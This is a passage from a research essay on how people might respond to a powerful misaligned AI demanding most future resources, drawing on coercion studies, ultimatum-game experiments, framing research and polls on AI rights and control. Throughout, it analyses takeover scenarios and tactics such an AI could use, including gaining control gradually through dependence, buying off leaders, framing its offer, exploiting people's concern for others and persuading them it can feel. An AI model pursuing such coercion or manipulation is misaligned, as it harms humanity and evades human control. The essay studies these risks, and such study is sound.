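Other researchers put more weight on what the challenger demands. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun (2015) examined 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states. The United States tried coercion in 23 of them and failed about half the time, most often because its demands threatened the weaker state's survival. According to the book's introduction, half of those failures were resolved only by war. In one example, Iraq in 1991, Saddam Hussein had only a slim chance in a ground war, but Haun argues that conceding would have endangered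 both the Iraqi state and his regime.

This evidence covers one great power and a small number of cases that the researcher had to interpret. A demand may look like a threat to a state's survival partly because the state resisted it fiercely. Still, the pattern fits López, whom the allies required to give up power, and the Japanese generals who feared for the emperor.

Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, used two large collections of international disputes and crises to test several explanations for why weak states resist stronger ones. A weak state might doubt that the stronger one would carry out its threat, expect guerrilla resistance to make an occupation too costly, place a special value on sovereignty and territory, or have institutions that make concessions difficult. Their results support the explanations based on doubts about the threat and on what states value.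 However, many entries in those collections involve no demand. When Sechser compared them with his own list, only 124 of 1,881 disputes and 117 of 435 crises matched, even under generous matching rules.

Weaker sides sometimes win. Arreguin-Toft (2001) studied nearly 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was several times stronger in soldiers and population. The stronger side won about 71% of them, but fewer than half of those that began after 1950. Andrew Mack had earlier argued that the side with more resolve usually wins, and that great powers often have little at stake in small wars. Arreguin-Toft thinks the combination of the two sides' strategies matters more. Weaker sides did best when they avoided the kind of fighting the stronger side had prepared for, as when they answered a conventional invasion with guerrilla war.

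These wins give humanity little reason for optimism. Guerrillas usually win by outlasting an opponent that tires of the war or has to govern a hostile population. An AI would be fighting for most of the reachable universe, so by Mack's theory it would have plenty of resolve, and it would have no voters to pressure it to withdraw. It might not need to govern people at all.

### The missing cases

Studies of threats miss many cases where weak states gave in. Suppose a great power wants something from 100 weaker states. Seventy give in at a hint, before it makes any explicit threat, and 11 of the remaining 30 comply once it does. A researcher who counted only explicit threats would be looking at the 30 states that were hardest to persuade, and would report a compliance rate of 37% when 81% of all the states had complied.

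Sechser tried to reduce this problem by searching for threats that worked at once without causing a crisis, which older collections tend to leave out. But he required an explicit demand, because otherwise nobody could be sure that both sides understood what was being demanded. His data therefore exclude governments that changed their policy to please a powerful neighbour before anyone asked. They also exclude threats that great powers never made because they expected a refusal, and counting those would lower the success rate.

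A public ultimatum from an AI would resemble the recorded cases, so Sechser's figures are a reasonable, if rough, starting point for predicting the response. They are a poor guide to an AI that never issues an ultimatum, because people might concede a great deal without anything a historian would record as a threat if the AI gained control of resources gradually, through contracts, favours and governments' growing dependence on it.

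### Would the same reasons apply to an AI?

The Melians counted on Sparta, Belgium on Britain and France, and Japan on Soviet mediation. Humanity has no known ally outside Earth. The nearest substitute would be another powerful AI, either one that shared human goals or a member of a hostile coalition that could gain by changing sides. Refusing an offer in the hope that such an AI would appear would be much the same gamble the Melians took, unless people already had evidence that it existed and was willing to help.

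Humans would also have less reason to doubt the threat than weak states do. A weak state can reasonably wonder whether a superpower will go to war over a minor dispute, but an AI demanding nearly everything would have an obvious reason to fight. Humans could still easily make Erkko's other kind of mistake, misreading what the stronger side intends.

Fear of further demands is probably the main reason for the resistance, and the experience of the Baltic states shows that this fear can be justified. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. They report that a survey experiment, in which Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China, supported this. A powerful state can offset this problem with a reputation for restraint, but a new AI would have no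 such record.

In Sechser's model, a target resists today's demand to look tougher in tomorrow's dispute, and the effect depends on how much is at stake tomorrow. In the example above, the target with the higher cost of fighting would accept a demand for 90% in a single dispute, but would refuse anything above 86% if a second dispute half as important might follow. If an AI took most of the universe and left people about 5%, only that 5% would remain to fight over later, and the limit would rise back to about 89.6%. Under linear value, then, people would gain little by refusing in order to build a reputation. Someone who mainly wants to keep the Earth would disagree, because the last few per cent would contain almost everything they cared about.

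Leaders' concern for their own survival could lead them to resist or to comply. López and Saddam resisted demands that would have removed them from power and perhaps led to their deaths. An AI could avoid such resistance by promising leaders safety and high office in the human part of the settlement, without giving up anything significant itself. Viskupic and Atkinson (2018), in *When states resist*, link leaders' decisions to the size of the group whose support keeps them in power. They expect democracies to become more likely to comply as the balance of power moves in their favour, so their theory gives no reason to expect democracies to be especially compliant towards a much stronger AI.

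Honour might be the motive for resistance most likely to carry over from a human opponent to an AI. The Athenians told the Melians that there was no shame in yielding to overwhelming strength, and the Melians chose to fight anyway. Some people might feel less humiliated by losing to a machine than to a rival nation, because no neighbouring people would celebrate their defeat, while others would find it worse. No historical case can settle this, because no state has ever faced an opponent that wasn't human.

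Haun's finding is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that people would settle, because a demand for nearly all future resources sounds like the kind that states resist to the end. In the cases above, though, resistance did not closely track the size of the demand. Belgium refused to grant a right of passage, while Denmark accepted a full occupation. Denmark's leaders could tell themselves that the state would continue, with its king and parliament in place, because the German note had promised this. An AI that left existing governments in charge of the Earth would likewise let people keep the institutions they live under, and would be asking them to give up a future that few of them think about.

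How the AI framed its demand could also matter. Under Sechser's rules, a demand that a state can satisfy by doing nothing counts as deterrence, and other researchers have found that threats to deter an attack on another state succeed about 50% to 59% of the time. He considers the comparison with his own figure of 41.4% tentative. A demand to hand over the chip factories and the off-switch would require people to surrender something they hold, while a demand not to interfere as the AI settles other galaxies would only require them to stand aside, even though they could lose almost all of the reachable universe by doing so.

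## How people respond to unequal offers and hostile rule

Governments made the decisions in these historical cases, and most of the people who suffered the consequences had no say. Economists and psychologists have studied individuals more directly, by offering them unequal shares of real money. During the Cold War, pollsters asked people whether they would rather fight a nuclear war or live under communism.

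### The ultimatum game

The standard experiment on unequal offers is the ultimatum game, whose rules are given in *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games* (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, 1996). One player, the proposer, offers another, the responder, part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

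Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first such experiment in 1982. They gave each of 21 pairs of economics students in Cologne between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. A third of the proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37%. Some responders turned money down, and refusals became more common when the students played again a week later. In a 2003 survey of later experiments, the economist Colin Camerer reported that responders rarely refuse offers of 40% or more, but refuse offers below 20% about half the time.

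If people treated an AI's offer of 10% the same way, at least half might refuse it. But refusing a tenth of $10 costs only a dollar, and economists have long wondered whether people would still refuse if the sums were large.

Moderate increases in the stakes make little difference to how often people refuse offers. Hoffman and colleagues found no significant change between games played for $10 and for $100. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the game in Indonesia, where she could afford to offer three times what the average participant spent in a month. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, though some still refused.

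*Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with much larger sums in villages in north-east India. The sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest being about 40 weeks' wages. Proposers rarely make very low offers, so the instructions told them that a responder who wanted to earn money should accept any offer. As the sums grew, the refusal rate for offers of a similar percentage fell almost to zero. Only one of the 24 people offered a share of the largest sum refused it. Rejecting a tenth of that sum to punish a stranger for being greedy would have meant giving up about a month's pay.

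This is the best experimental evidence that people would accept a small share of something enormous. However, the villagers were dividing a windfall, so accepting didn't require them to give up anything they already owned. A settlement with an AI might require people to surrender armies, factories and control of their own affairs.

### What refusing would achieve

People who refuse a low offer in the ultimatum game can be sure of hurting the proposer. Someone who turns down $1 out of $10 loses a dollar and costs the proposer nine. War against an AI is a much less efficient punishment. In the running example, where the AI has a 95% chance of winning, humans who refuse a 10% share lose 5.5 percentage points on average, and the AI loses only 4.5.

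A model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 shows how much this matters. They assume that people dislike having less than someone else. If a person receives a share s and the other side receives 1 − s, the person values the outcome at

s − a(1 − 2s),

where a measures how much they dislike being behind. In the ultimatum game, refusing is worth 0, so the smallest share they will accept is a/(1 + 2a).

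In the running example, refusing leads to one of three outcomes. Humans have a 4.5% chance of getting everything, the AI has an 85.5% chance of getting everything, and there is a 10% chance that both get nothing. If people don't mind having more than the AI, fighting is worth 0.045 − 0.855a to them, and the smallest share they will accept is

(0.045 + 0.145a)/(1 + 2a).

Fehr and Schmidt suggested four values of a to represent the variety of people in experiments.

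| Dislike of having less (a) | Estimated part of the population | Least acceptable share in the ultimatum game | Least acceptable share in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Anything above zero | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% | 6.9% |

A person who would insist on a third of the money in a laboratory experiment would accept about 6% of the universe from the AI, because fighting would probably leave the AI with everything, the outcome that person dislikes most. All four minimums are well below the 14.5% that the AI would concede, so a dislike of inequality would not prevent a deal.

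The model includes only how much each side ends up with. People may also refuse an offer because they find it insulting, and then their decision depends partly on who made the offer and why.

### Offers from machines

In 1995, Sally Blount tested whether the smallest share of $10 that people would accept depended on who or what they were told had divided the money. When another player made the offer and would keep the rest, people demanded at least $2.91 on average. When a random device set the division, they were willing to accept $1.20. For any given split, the other player received the same amount in both cases, but nobody had chosen to be greedy when the device set it.

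In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues reported a similar result from 19 people who played the game in a brain scanner. Participants refused offers of $1 or $2 out of $10 more often when they thought a person had made them than when they thought a computer had. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region that other studies have linked to pain and disgust.

Blount's random device and Sanfey's computer had no goals and could not benefit from the money, so these results may not mean that people would tolerate a bad offer from an AI more readily than one from a human enemy. A misaligned AI that demanded most of the universe would want it for something and would have chosen how little to leave. It would resemble Blount's self-interested player more than her random device.

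Experiments with language models are closer to the case of a misaligned AI because people bargain with a system that can reason about its offers. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) recruited 78 people in Osaka and divided them into three groups of 26. One group bargained with other people and the other two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points, with each point worth 40 yen if the experimenters picked that round for payment. Unlike in the ultimatum game, a player who refused the first offer could make a counteroffer, and a third offer could follow if the other player refused that. Delay reduced the points' value for both players.

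People accepted first offers below half about as often from a human proposer (85.3%) as from the AI (86.0%). Those who refused the AI usually gave up money by doing so. The AI nearly always offered 40 points, and after one refusal the responder's points were worth only 40% of their original value, so even a responder who then got all 100 points would have earned no more than by accepting. In all 18 cases where someone refused the AI's first offer, their counteroffer would have left them worse off even if the AI had accepted it.

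In the third group, the AI's earnings could go to a person, because each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI had earned in a game against somebody else. Acceptance of unequal offers rose to 97.6%. Fu and colleagues attribute this to concern for the person who might lose the money. But they told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, not explicitly that the AI's points could go to someone else, so some participants may have been trying to protect their own payment. Each group also had 26 people making about five decisions each, so the comparison is less certain than it would be if every decision came from a different person.

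If Fu and colleagues are right about the motive, the third group is the most relevant to a settlement, because refusing an AI's terms would endanger billions of other people. The AI might also exploit this motive by promising part of its own share to hospitals or poor countries, so that anyone who voted to fight would seem to be taking something from them.

Other studies that Fu and colleagues review have less consistent results. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that in a repeated ultimatum game, people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found little overall difference between human and algorithmic opponents. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many responders would pay to face a human instead of an AI. None of these experiments shows how people would react to a very low offer from a machine that could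 kill them. An AI that offered 40% of the universe would also be far more generous than the one in the running example.

### Things people refuse to sell

A larger offer can make people angrier if they believe the thing they are asked to give up should never be sold. Psychologists call this belief a sacred value. Sacred values can be secular, and most parents, for example, would refuse to name a price for their child.

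Philip Tetlock and colleagues showed in 2000 that people object even to someone considering such a trade. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. They disapproved more of an administrator who chose the boy after long thought than of one who chose him immediately. But when the administrator had to choose between two children, they preferred one who took his time. A president who carefully studied an AI's offer might therefore lose support before accepting it.

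In a 2007 paper, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested sacred values in a real conflict by surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the participant's side to give up something important, such as land, sovereignty over Jerusalem or the right of refugees to return. The researchers counted participants as holding a sacred value if they said such a concession could never be acceptable, however great the benefit. Almost half of the settlers said this about giving up land.

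Participants saw one of three versions of a deal. The first contained only the basic compromise, the second added a material benefit, such as money or a life free from violence, and the third instead added a painful symbolic concession by the other side. For example, settlers might read that Palestinians would give up their sacred claim to a right of return. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition, while the symbolic concession reduced both. People who opposed the compromise but did not regard the issue as sacred became less hostile when offered the material benefit.

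Atran and Robert Axelrod found a similar pattern when they interviewed political leaders. When they asked Musa Abu Marzook, then deputy head of the Palestinian organisation Hamas, about a peace deal with generous economic aid, he said his people did not sell themselves for any amount. He was more receptive to the idea of an Israeli apology for the events of 1948, and called it important as a beginning.

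Few people now regard distant galaxies as sacred, so an AI that asked only for those might face little resistance on those grounds. It would face much more if it wanted control of Jerusalem or Mecca, or the power to decide how people raise their children. Offering another million galaxies in exchange for a holy city would probably make the reaction worse. Some people also consider human self-government sacred, and they might regard the whole settlement as a bribe.

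The AI might find symbolic concessions attractive because they would take almost none of its resources. It could acknowledge that humans had a rightful claim to the universe and that its threat was wrong. But the concessions in the 2007 experiment worked at least partly because the other side was giving up something it held dear. If an AI gained four billion galaxies by apologising, people would have little reason to think the apology was sincere.

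These participants were also judging hypothetical deals, and the study measured their anger and support for violence, not whether they would fight. A person can denounce a deal in an interview and still live under it peacefully. The participants also had a reasonable chance of surviving if the talks failed. People might compromise their sacred values if everyone who holds those values would otherwise die, though religious martyrs show that not everyone would.

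### Survival gained or a universe lost

People are more willing to gamble when every option looks like a loss. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people in Israel to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. Four-fifths took the certain gain. When the researchers changed the gains to losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average.

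The same outcome can look like a gain or a loss depending on what people compare it with. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the first. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under the first programme, only 22% chose it. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 participants in 36 groups and found an effect about half as large.

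An AI would presumably describe its offer as survival plus millions of galaxies. Opponents of the settlement could describe the same terms as the certain loss of nearly the entire universe, with war as the only chance to keep it. A model that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 can show how much difference this might make. It values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. People also treat a probability p as if it were

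w(p) = p^c/(p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these numbers, people give small chances too much weight and near-certainties too little.

If people compare every outcome with extinction, fighting in the running example offers a 4.5% chance of gaining everything, which they treat as about 12.5%. The smallest share s they will accept satisfies s^0.88 = 0.125, so s is about 9.4%. If they instead compare every outcome with owning the whole universe, fighting carries a 95.5% chance of losing everything, which they treat as about 86%. A settlement is a certain loss of 1 − s. The factor of 2.25 applies to both options and cancels out, so (1 − s)^0.88 = 0.86 and s is about 15.9%.

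| What people compare the outcome with | How they see war | Least acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A small chance of gaining everything | 9.4% |
| Owning the whole universe | A small chance of losing nothing | 15.9% |

The AI would concede at most 14.5%, so in this model the description alone could determine whether a deal is possible. Both minimums are well above the 4.5% that a risk-neutral person would accept, because people exaggerate their small chance of winning. If the AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and humans had a 0.1% chance, the two minimums would fall to about 0.8% and 1.4%, and humans would still reject an offer of 0.05% under either description.

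These figures show only how framing could affect the decision. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the numbers in their formula from the choices of 25 graduate students about modest sums of money. The calculation also leaves out any deaths in the war and assumes that people can think of the universe as theirs to lose, although most have never expected to own anything beyond Earth.

Framing might also matter less once people had argued about the offer. James Druckman reported in 2004 that framing effects often shrank or disappeared when people heard the opposite description, or discussed the problem with others who had heard it. Most voters would probably hear both descriptions in a public debate lasting weeks, but if the AI allowed only a few hours, many would hear only the AI's description.

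### Choosing between nuclear war and communist rule

During the Berlin crisis, when the Soviet Union was trying to force Western troops out of the city, Gallup polled the British public on a choice similar to the one Hook and Russell argued over. It asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time magazine reported that 31% chose communist rule, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer.

Of those who answered, about 60% preferred to live under communism. Because so many refused to answer, support for communist rule across the whole country could have been anywhere from 31% to 79%. Time also called the question loaded. People had to choose between a political system and their own death, with no mention of the chance that Britain might win or that a threat to fight might prevent the war.

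Americans seem to have answered very differently. *Better Dead Than Red*, part of an online exhibition about civil defence, reports that 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism in a 1961 poll. It doesn't name the pollster or give the wording, so this figure is weaker evidence than the British one. If the figure is even roughly correct, two allies facing the same enemy in the same crisis gave nearly opposite answers.

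One possible reason is that Americans thought they were more likely to survive. In the British poll, 3% thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. When Gallup asked Americans about their own chances several months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, 5% called them very good, 52% called them poor, and 37% called them "just 50-50". Someone who expects an even chance of surviving faces a much less drastic choice than the slogan suggests. The two surveys used different questions at different times, so the comparison is only suggestive.

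Later European polls found little support for giving in to Soviet pressure. In *Pacifist-Neutralism in Western Europe*, Voorhoeve reports a March 1981 survey that asked people in five countries how their country could best provide for its security. Respondents chose from a list that included several versions of the NATO alliance and an independent European force. The last option was to "rely on greater accommodation to the interests of the Soviet Union".

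| Country | Chose accommodation with the Soviet Union | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2% | 18% |
| Britain | 3% | 24% |
| West Germany | 6% | 5% |
| Netherlands | 6% | 27% |
| France | 7% | 33% |

These people had an alternative to war or surrender because they had a nuclear-armed ally. Voorhoeve notes that large majorities trusted the United States to help them if the Soviet Union attacked. Alliance with a superpower seemed to offer both peace and freedom, so they had little reason to accommodate Moscow. Humans facing an AI capable of takeover would have no such option. In February 1981, when the alternative was a "policy of strength" rather than an alliance, two-thirds of West Germans and half of the French preferred reconciliation with the Soviet Union.

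People may also give pollsters bold answers because the answers have no consequences. Flynn and Rattinger, in *The Public and Atlantic Defense*, found that strong majorities in seven Western countries supported armed resistance to an attack, but there was much less support for the spending that resistance would require. They concluded that surveys could never show how people would respond in a real crisis. Similarly, in a 2001 review, the economists John List and Craig Gallet calculated that people said they would pay, on average, about three times what they paid when the money was real.

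Many respondents may have had no opinion before the interviewer asked. Rattinger, in *The Federal Republic of Germany*, describes how people who seldom think about defence come up with answers on the spot, then contradict themselves a few questions later. They may call for strong conventional forces and also name the military as the first place to cut spending. Small changes in wording also affect their answers, such as whether the question mentions "strategic systems" or "nuclear missiles".

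Before polling the public on a settlement with an AI, pollsters could test whether the framing of the offer changes people's answers. They could describe the offer to half the sample as gaining survival and to the other half as losing the universe, and tell both halves how likely humans were to win a conflict with the AI. If the two halves gave very different answers, a government could not treat either result as the public's consent.

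## What the public says about AI rights, autonomy and control

American pollsters have recently asked whether an AI should have legal rights, whether it should be free of human control, and how much people worry about losing that control. The answers show what people would give an AI while humans are still in charge, which may be quite different from what they would concede to an AI that could defeat them.

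### Tools or holders of rights

*Poll* (2026) reports a survey by the news site The Center Square, for which the firm Noble Predictive Insights questioned 2,585 people between 1 and 4 June 2026. Among registered voters, 77% thought AI should always be treated as a tool that humans control, 11% thought advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were not sure. Support for rights or personhood was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans, 21% among people under 30, and 24% among Black respondents.

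Respondents had only two positions to choose from, so "always" may be a less firm refusal than it sounds. Some may have wanted people to keep control of AI and also wanted a law against mistreating it, as many countries have for farm animals, and they would probably have chosen the tool option.

Americans seem much more generous toward AI in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to animals and AI, first ran it in November and December 2021 with 1,232 US adults. About 75% agreed that sentient AIs (AIs that can feel) deserve to be treated with respect, and about 48% agreed that they belong in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for them, more than three times the share in the June 2026 poll.

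Many of the same Americans would rather that nobody built a sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on the third wave, from late 2024, in which 66% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. People can consistently support both a ban and rights, since someone who thinks a sentient AI would have a claim on us has a good reason not to create one. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions that the institute ran another wave in 2025 but doesn't give results.

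### What the word "sentient" changes

The AIMS questions ask people to suppose that an AI can feel. In the 2024 sample, 17% thought sentient AIs already existed, 45% thought they did not and 38% were unsure. Most people were therefore judging a hypothetical AI, whereas respondents to the June 2026 question about "advanced AI systems" may have pictured a better version of the chatbots they already use.

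The gap between 38% and 11% has other causes too. AIMS counts people who only "somewhat agree" and leaves out those with no opinion. Leaving out the unsure in the June 2026 poll would raise support for rights only from 11% to 12.5%, so how AIMS treats people with no opinion explains little of the gap. The question format may matter more, because people tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, and a choice between two positions removes that tendency. The surveys were also about three years apart.

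*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because it asked the same people about both kinds of AI. It surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. By "subjective experience" it meant having one's own viewpoint on the world, with perceptions and feelings such as pleasure or pain. Respondents said whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for those groups' own sake.

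| Group whose welfare society should protect | Public who agreed | AI researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| Business corporations and organisations | 49% | 47% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |

Support for protecting AI roughly doubled among the public and almost quadrupled among researchers when the AI could feel. Even then, it was about as high as support for protecting corporations and only half as high as support for protecting animals.

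An AI that wanted sympathy would therefore have a reason to convince people that it could feel, whether or not the philosophical arguments for counting its interests were sound. That might be difficult, because the median member of the public wanted to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median estimate of the chance that any such AI existed was 5% for 2024 and 30% for 2034.

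An AI that persuaded people during a negotiation that it had feelings might gain some support for its claims, but it might also frighten people and lose some of their trust in its promises. In the same survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and only 14% disagreed. Fewer people, about 38%, thought subjective experience would let an AI behave more morally towards humanity, and 24% disagreed.

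### Freedom from human control

Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents which rights and duties an AI should have if they were confident that it had subjective experience. The autonomy item was whether the AI should be able to "act freely and not be under the control of others". The examples of civil and political rights were free expression, citizenship, entering into contracts and voting. "Computing rights" included updates and maintenance, access to energy and self-development.

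| What the AI should have | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 28% | 57% | 19% |
| "Computing rights" | 49% | 29% | 35% | 40% |
| Some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% | 49% |
| Autonomy from the control of others | 33% | 51% | 29% | 57% |
| Accountability for its actions | 77% | 10% | 74% | 13% |

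The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know. Both groups were more willing to protect an AI from harm than to release it from control, and large majorities wanted to hold it responsible for its actions.

Of these items, the one on autonomy comes closest to a settlement, because an AI with its own galaxies would be outside human control. A third of the public would accept that much independence for an AI they believed could feel. But nobody told them that the AI would have goals opposed to theirs or own most of the universe. Many may have imagined a single machine living peacefully under human law, much as Barnett expects misaligned AIs to do.

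Half of the public supported computing rights for AI, and this support could have larger consequences than people realised. The examples given for these rights included routine maintenance and self-development, which would shift power towards the AI. Researchers were less willing to grant these rights, perhaps because they had a clearer idea of what an AI might do with more energy and the freedom to change itself. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant after a correction for the many comparisons in the survey.

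About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered these items, so sampling error alone is around five or six percentage points. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part. They had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and more than three-quarters worked or studied at universities, so they may not represent the people who build the most capable systems at AI companies.

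Another weakness of the public sample is that Dreksler and colleagues recruited it through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 Prolific users and to a nationally representative sample, and found significant differences on 82% of the items. The Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk from it. Only 57% of them supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the representative sample. Differences in age, income, politics and experience of AI explained little of the gap in moral concern, so researchers could not easily correct for it. The figures from Dreksler and colleagues may therefore understate both the public's moral concern for AI and the risk it sees from AI.

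### Fear of losing control

Polls about control of AI, rather than its rights, show wide agreement. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, about eight in ten US adults said it should be extremely or very important to their government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. Most respondents (64%) thought AI was developing too fast.

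YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most were worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more were worried that people would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

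These answers suggest that people want control over AI but also want things that conflict with it. For example, a country that slows down to keep its AI systems safe may fall behind one that does not. Respondents can support both safety and keeping up with other countries in a poll because nobody asks them which they would give up.

An October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about specific dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results:

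- 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.
- 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.
- 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans.

The 62% figure is about dependence on AI. People who worry about dependence may be thinking of a gradual loss of control that involves no ultimatum, or of everyday reliance, such as students who can't write an essay without a chatbot.

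It is even harder to draw conclusions from the third who saw a high risk of extinction. They might readily accept a small share because they take the alternative seriously, but they might also be the least willing to trust an AI's promise. The pollsters did not ask how probable a "high risk" was, so one person may have meant 5% and another 50%.

All three polls came after leaders of AI companies had publicly warned about the technology and called for slower development, so some of the worry might fade if the news changed. The steady rise in support for a ban on sentient AI since 2021 suggests that some of the worry predates those warnings.

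### Rights granted from strength

In all of these polls, respondents decide what to give an AI that cannot take anything from them, so they lose nothing by denying it rights. If 77% of voters want AI to remain a tool, we can't infer how many would fight a war with a 5% chance of victory to keep it one. Many might fight, but others might accept a small share of future resources once they believed that refusing would kill their families.

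Support for AI rights is also a poor guide to what people would concede. Someone who favours votes for sentient AIs may still be outraged when one demands most of the universe, just as someone who gives generously to charity may resist a mugger. Supporters and opponents of AI rights could each include people who would settle and people who would fight.

The polls on control have a similar limitation. Eight in ten Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, but they were asked while that still seemed possible. If control had already failed, people would have to choose between two outcomes they disliked, and their earlier preference for human control doesn't show which they would pick.

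Rights are also separate from resources, since an AI could have free speech and own nothing, or own four billion galaxies and have no legal status in a human court. All of these samples of the public are American. About a third of the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues lived in Europe and 18% in Asia, but they are hardly typical of the populations there.

### A question that would measure the reservation point

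To estimate the worst settlement people would accept, a pollster would have to describe the offer, the chance of winning a war and the chance that the AI would keep its word. The question might read as follows, with the values in brackets varying at random between respondents:

> Imagine that an AI system has become powerful enough to fight every country at once. It wants nearly all the galaxies that anyone could ever reach, and it offers a permanent deal. Humanity would keep the Earth and [1%] of those galaxies (about [41 million]), and the AI would take the rest. If humanity refuses, there will be a war. Independent experts think humanity has a [5 in 100] chance of winning and keeping everything. If humanity loses, it will keep nothing, and about half of all people will die. The same experts think there is a [75 in 100] chance that the AI would keep its word. If it broke the deal, the result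 would be as bad as losing the war. If the whole world voted tomorrow, would you vote to accept the deal, or to refuse it and fight?

The share could be 0.05%, 1%, 5%, 15% or 50%. The chance of winning could be 1, 5, 20 or 50 in 100, and the chance that the AI keeps its word could be 30, 75 or 99 in 100. This makes 60 versions. With 6,000 respondents, 100 people would answer each version, giving a margin of error of about ten points for each. Analysts could get more precise estimates by fitting a curve to all the answers.

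Each person would then answer a second version, with a larger share if they had refused the first offer or a smaller one if they had accepted it. If someone refused 1% and accepted 5%, the smallest share they would accept would lie between the two. The pollster could then report the smallest share that half of the sample would accept at each combination of odds and trust. The first offer should vary at random because people tend to judge later numbers against the first one they see.

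A simple benchmark would help to interpret the answers. If q is the chance of winning and t is the chance that the AI keeps its word, someone who values resources linearly and ignores the deaths should accept a share only if it is at least q/t.

| Chance of winning | AI keeps its word 30% of the time | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 26.7% | 20.2% |
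| 50% | No share is enough | 66.7% | 50.5% |

Suppose most people accepted 1% of future resources when they had a 5% chance of winning and the AI had a 75% chance of keeping its word. That is far below the 6.7% benchmark for someone who values resources linearly. They might see little use for more galaxies, or they might want to prevent the deaths that would follow if the AI won. To find out which, the pollster could tell half of the sample that the AI would spare everyone even if it won. If acceptance were much lower in that half, preventing deaths would be the main reason.

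If most people instead refused 50% of future resources when they had a 5% chance of winning and the AI was almost certain to keep its word, a desire for more resources could not explain their refusal. Researchers could then ask for their main reason. Some might say that no share would be enough, which would suggest a sacred value. Others might say that nobody has the right to accept on everyone else's behalf, or that they did not believe the experts.

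Respondents may not believe the odds they are given, which could easily spoil the experiment. Someone who distrusts AI will not necessarily accept that an AI is 99% likely to keep a promise because the question says so. In research on the AIMS data that Pauketat summarizes, perceived risk and trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems predicted support for regulating AI. People would probably bring the same attitudes to a question about a settlement. The pollster should therefore ask respondents afterwards how likely they thought humanity was to win and the AI was to keep its word, then test whether those estimates predict their votes better than the stated odds do.

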